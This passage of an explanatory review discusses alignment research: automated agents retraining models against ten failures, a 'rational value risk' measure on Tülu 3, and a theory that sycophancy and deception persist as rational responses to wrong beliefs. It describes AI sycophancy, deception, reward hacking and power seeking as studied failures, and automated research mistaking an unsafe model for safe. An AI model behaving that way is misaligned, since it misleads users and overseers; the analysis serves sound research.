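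A final experiment more closely resembled how a company trains a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 chose additional training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to address all ten failures at once. The researchers rejected any data set that made one of the failures significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model was trained on around 2,400 added examples and scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. The early version had already had some alignment training, so the added examples do not account for the whole score.

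### What the ten failures leave out

All ten failures were common from the start, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a test only if the untrained model scored between 5% and 90% on it. The tests had about 200 examples on average. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect result on 200 examples is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The researchers leave rare and unknown failures to future work, because an agent has nothing to improve when no test can detect the problem.

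The hallucination tests did not cover rare facts either, since they required the model to stay faithful to a supplied document. The tests of concealed uncertainty are more relevant to abstention, and their results support the view that training can change how readily a model says it does not know.

Several of the ten involve value trade-offs. Sycophancy pits truth against pleasing a user, and some tests of power seeking and reward hacking use adventure games in which harmful conduct earns points. But in each case the test designers had already decided which answer was right. The results show that training can move a model towards a settled answer, but not whether it helps when people disagree or a specification contradicts itself.

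Automated research may be less reliable on unsettled trade-offs, which lack the existing tests that the agents in Anthropic's study could rely on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Many alignment tasks have no clear criterion of success, so people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors and conclude that an unsafe model is safe.

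### Failing to act on learned values

Training may also give a model the right values without making it act on them. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) argues that even a well-aligned model can fail to choose the answers that best serve the values it has learned. The paper measures this failure as "rational value risk", the average value of an ideal reasoner's answers minus the average value of the model's own.

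They followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's risk after each stage. A risk of 0 is ideal.

| Test | Fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (conversation) | 0.675 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
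| AlpacaEval (conversation) | 0.884 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.412 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.724 | 0.361 | 0.342 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.602 |
| MathArena (recent competitions) | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

Training clearly helped on most tests, and DPO usually helped most. Qian and He conclude that alignment reduces irrationality but cannot remove it, but their measure does not support a conclusion that specific. For mathematics and programming, they assume that an ideal reasoner always gets full marks, so the risk is the share of wrong answers. A small model that fails 99% of competition problems may value correct answers but not know how to find them. GPT-5.5's risk on MathArena was 0.431, so much of the small model's failure probably reflects limited ability.

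For conversation, Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the ideal reasoner and a related model as the judge. The resulting risk measures how much higher the judge rates the stronger model's replies, so it again mixes ability with values. The gap was smaller when models did their own judging. On AlpacaEval, it was 0.007 for the fully trained Tülu model and about zero for Qwen2.5-72B. These models may have been biased toward their own replies, but by their own ratings those replies fell little short of the ideal.

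Better evidence for the claim comes from experiments that did not change the models' weights. Qian and He asked models the same question several times and took the most common answer. Increasing the number of attempts from two to 32 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on MATH from 45.1% to 21.2%, and Tülu's from 33.3% to 18.2%. So for many questions, these models already gave the right answer more often than any other, but could miss it on a single attempt.

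Some of those misses depend on the temperature, a setting that determines how often a model picks less likely words. Llama's error rate on MATH was 34.4% at a temperature of zero and 53.0% at one, the setting Qian and He used for their main results, although they describe the effect of temperature as small. Lowering the temperature requires no extra computation, whereas more attempts and longer reasoning do, and their benefits shrink. On school mathematics, allowing Tülu 256 tokens of reasoning lowered its error rate from 85.8% to 15.2%, while allowing 2,048 lowered it only to 12.3%. The errors that remain after alignment therefore come partly from limited computing resources, and the experiments do not show that any of them is fundamental.

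### Acting rationally on a wrong model of the world

Another explanation is that failures persist because they are rational responses to false beliefs. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy, hallucination and deception are "structural necessities" for an agent with a wrong model of the world. They criticise developers for treating these failures as temporary side effects of training.

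Their theory adapts work in economics on people who learn from experience but cannot represent the whole truth. An agent acts, observes the feedback and adopts whichever of its possible beliefs fits that feedback best. It then takes the action that looks best under that belief. A behaviour is stable if the feedback it produces leads the agent to repeat it.

Suppose an assistant whose only aim is approval can either agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. It can hold one of two beliefs about users, neither quite right.

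| | Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 70% | 80% |
| Belief that users want agreement | 70% | 40% |
| Belief that users want accuracy | 50% | 75% |

An assistant that always agrees gets 70% approval, exactly as the first belief predicts. Under that belief, a correction would get only 40%, so the assistant keeps agreeing and never discovers that corrections get more. Doubling the reward for approval doesn't change this, because agreeing still looks better. An assistant that always corrects people gets 80%, which fits the second belief better, so it keeps correcting them. Which behaviour persists depends on which one the assistant starts with.

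Similarly, Xu and colleagues argue from their theory that an agent's safety depends on its prior beliefs and does not improve smoothly as rewards increase. They report that experiments with six families of models matched their predictions, and that the models behaved safely only within narrow ranges of reward. They propose designing the agent's beliefs instead of only adjusting its rewards.

The theory takes the set of possible beliefs as given, so it leaves open where a wrong belief comes from. In the example, the assistant believes that users want agreement because it has only seen feedback on agreement. If the developer requires it to correct the user in just over a fifth of its training replies, the belief that users want accuracy fits the combined feedback better, and the assistant then prefers to correct people. This trap is a training artefact, because changing the data removes it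 without changing the two possible beliefs.

If an assistant cannot represent the idea that users want accuracy, no amount of feedback would teach it this, and the developer would have to change the model or its pretraining. Such a limit seems unlikely to explain sycophancy in current language models, since a short instruction can make them more informative or kinder.

Xu and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the combination of a wrong model of human preferences and imperfect or biased feedback. Developers influence both. "Structural necessity" therefore means that sycophancy follows if both conditions hold, not that every language model must meet them. The mathematical result about long-run behaviour also assumes an agent that keeps learning from the consequences of its own actions. This describes some reinforcement learning, but not a deployed model with fixed weights.

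The theory raises the question of whether the improvements in Anthropic's study would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test. If sycophancy is a stable response to ordinary feedback, a model that has learned to resist pressure may become sycophantic again when that feedback resumes. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a retrained model the same further training, but adding regular feedback on corrections for only one. If only the copy without this added feedback became sycophantic again, the missing feedback would be the cause.
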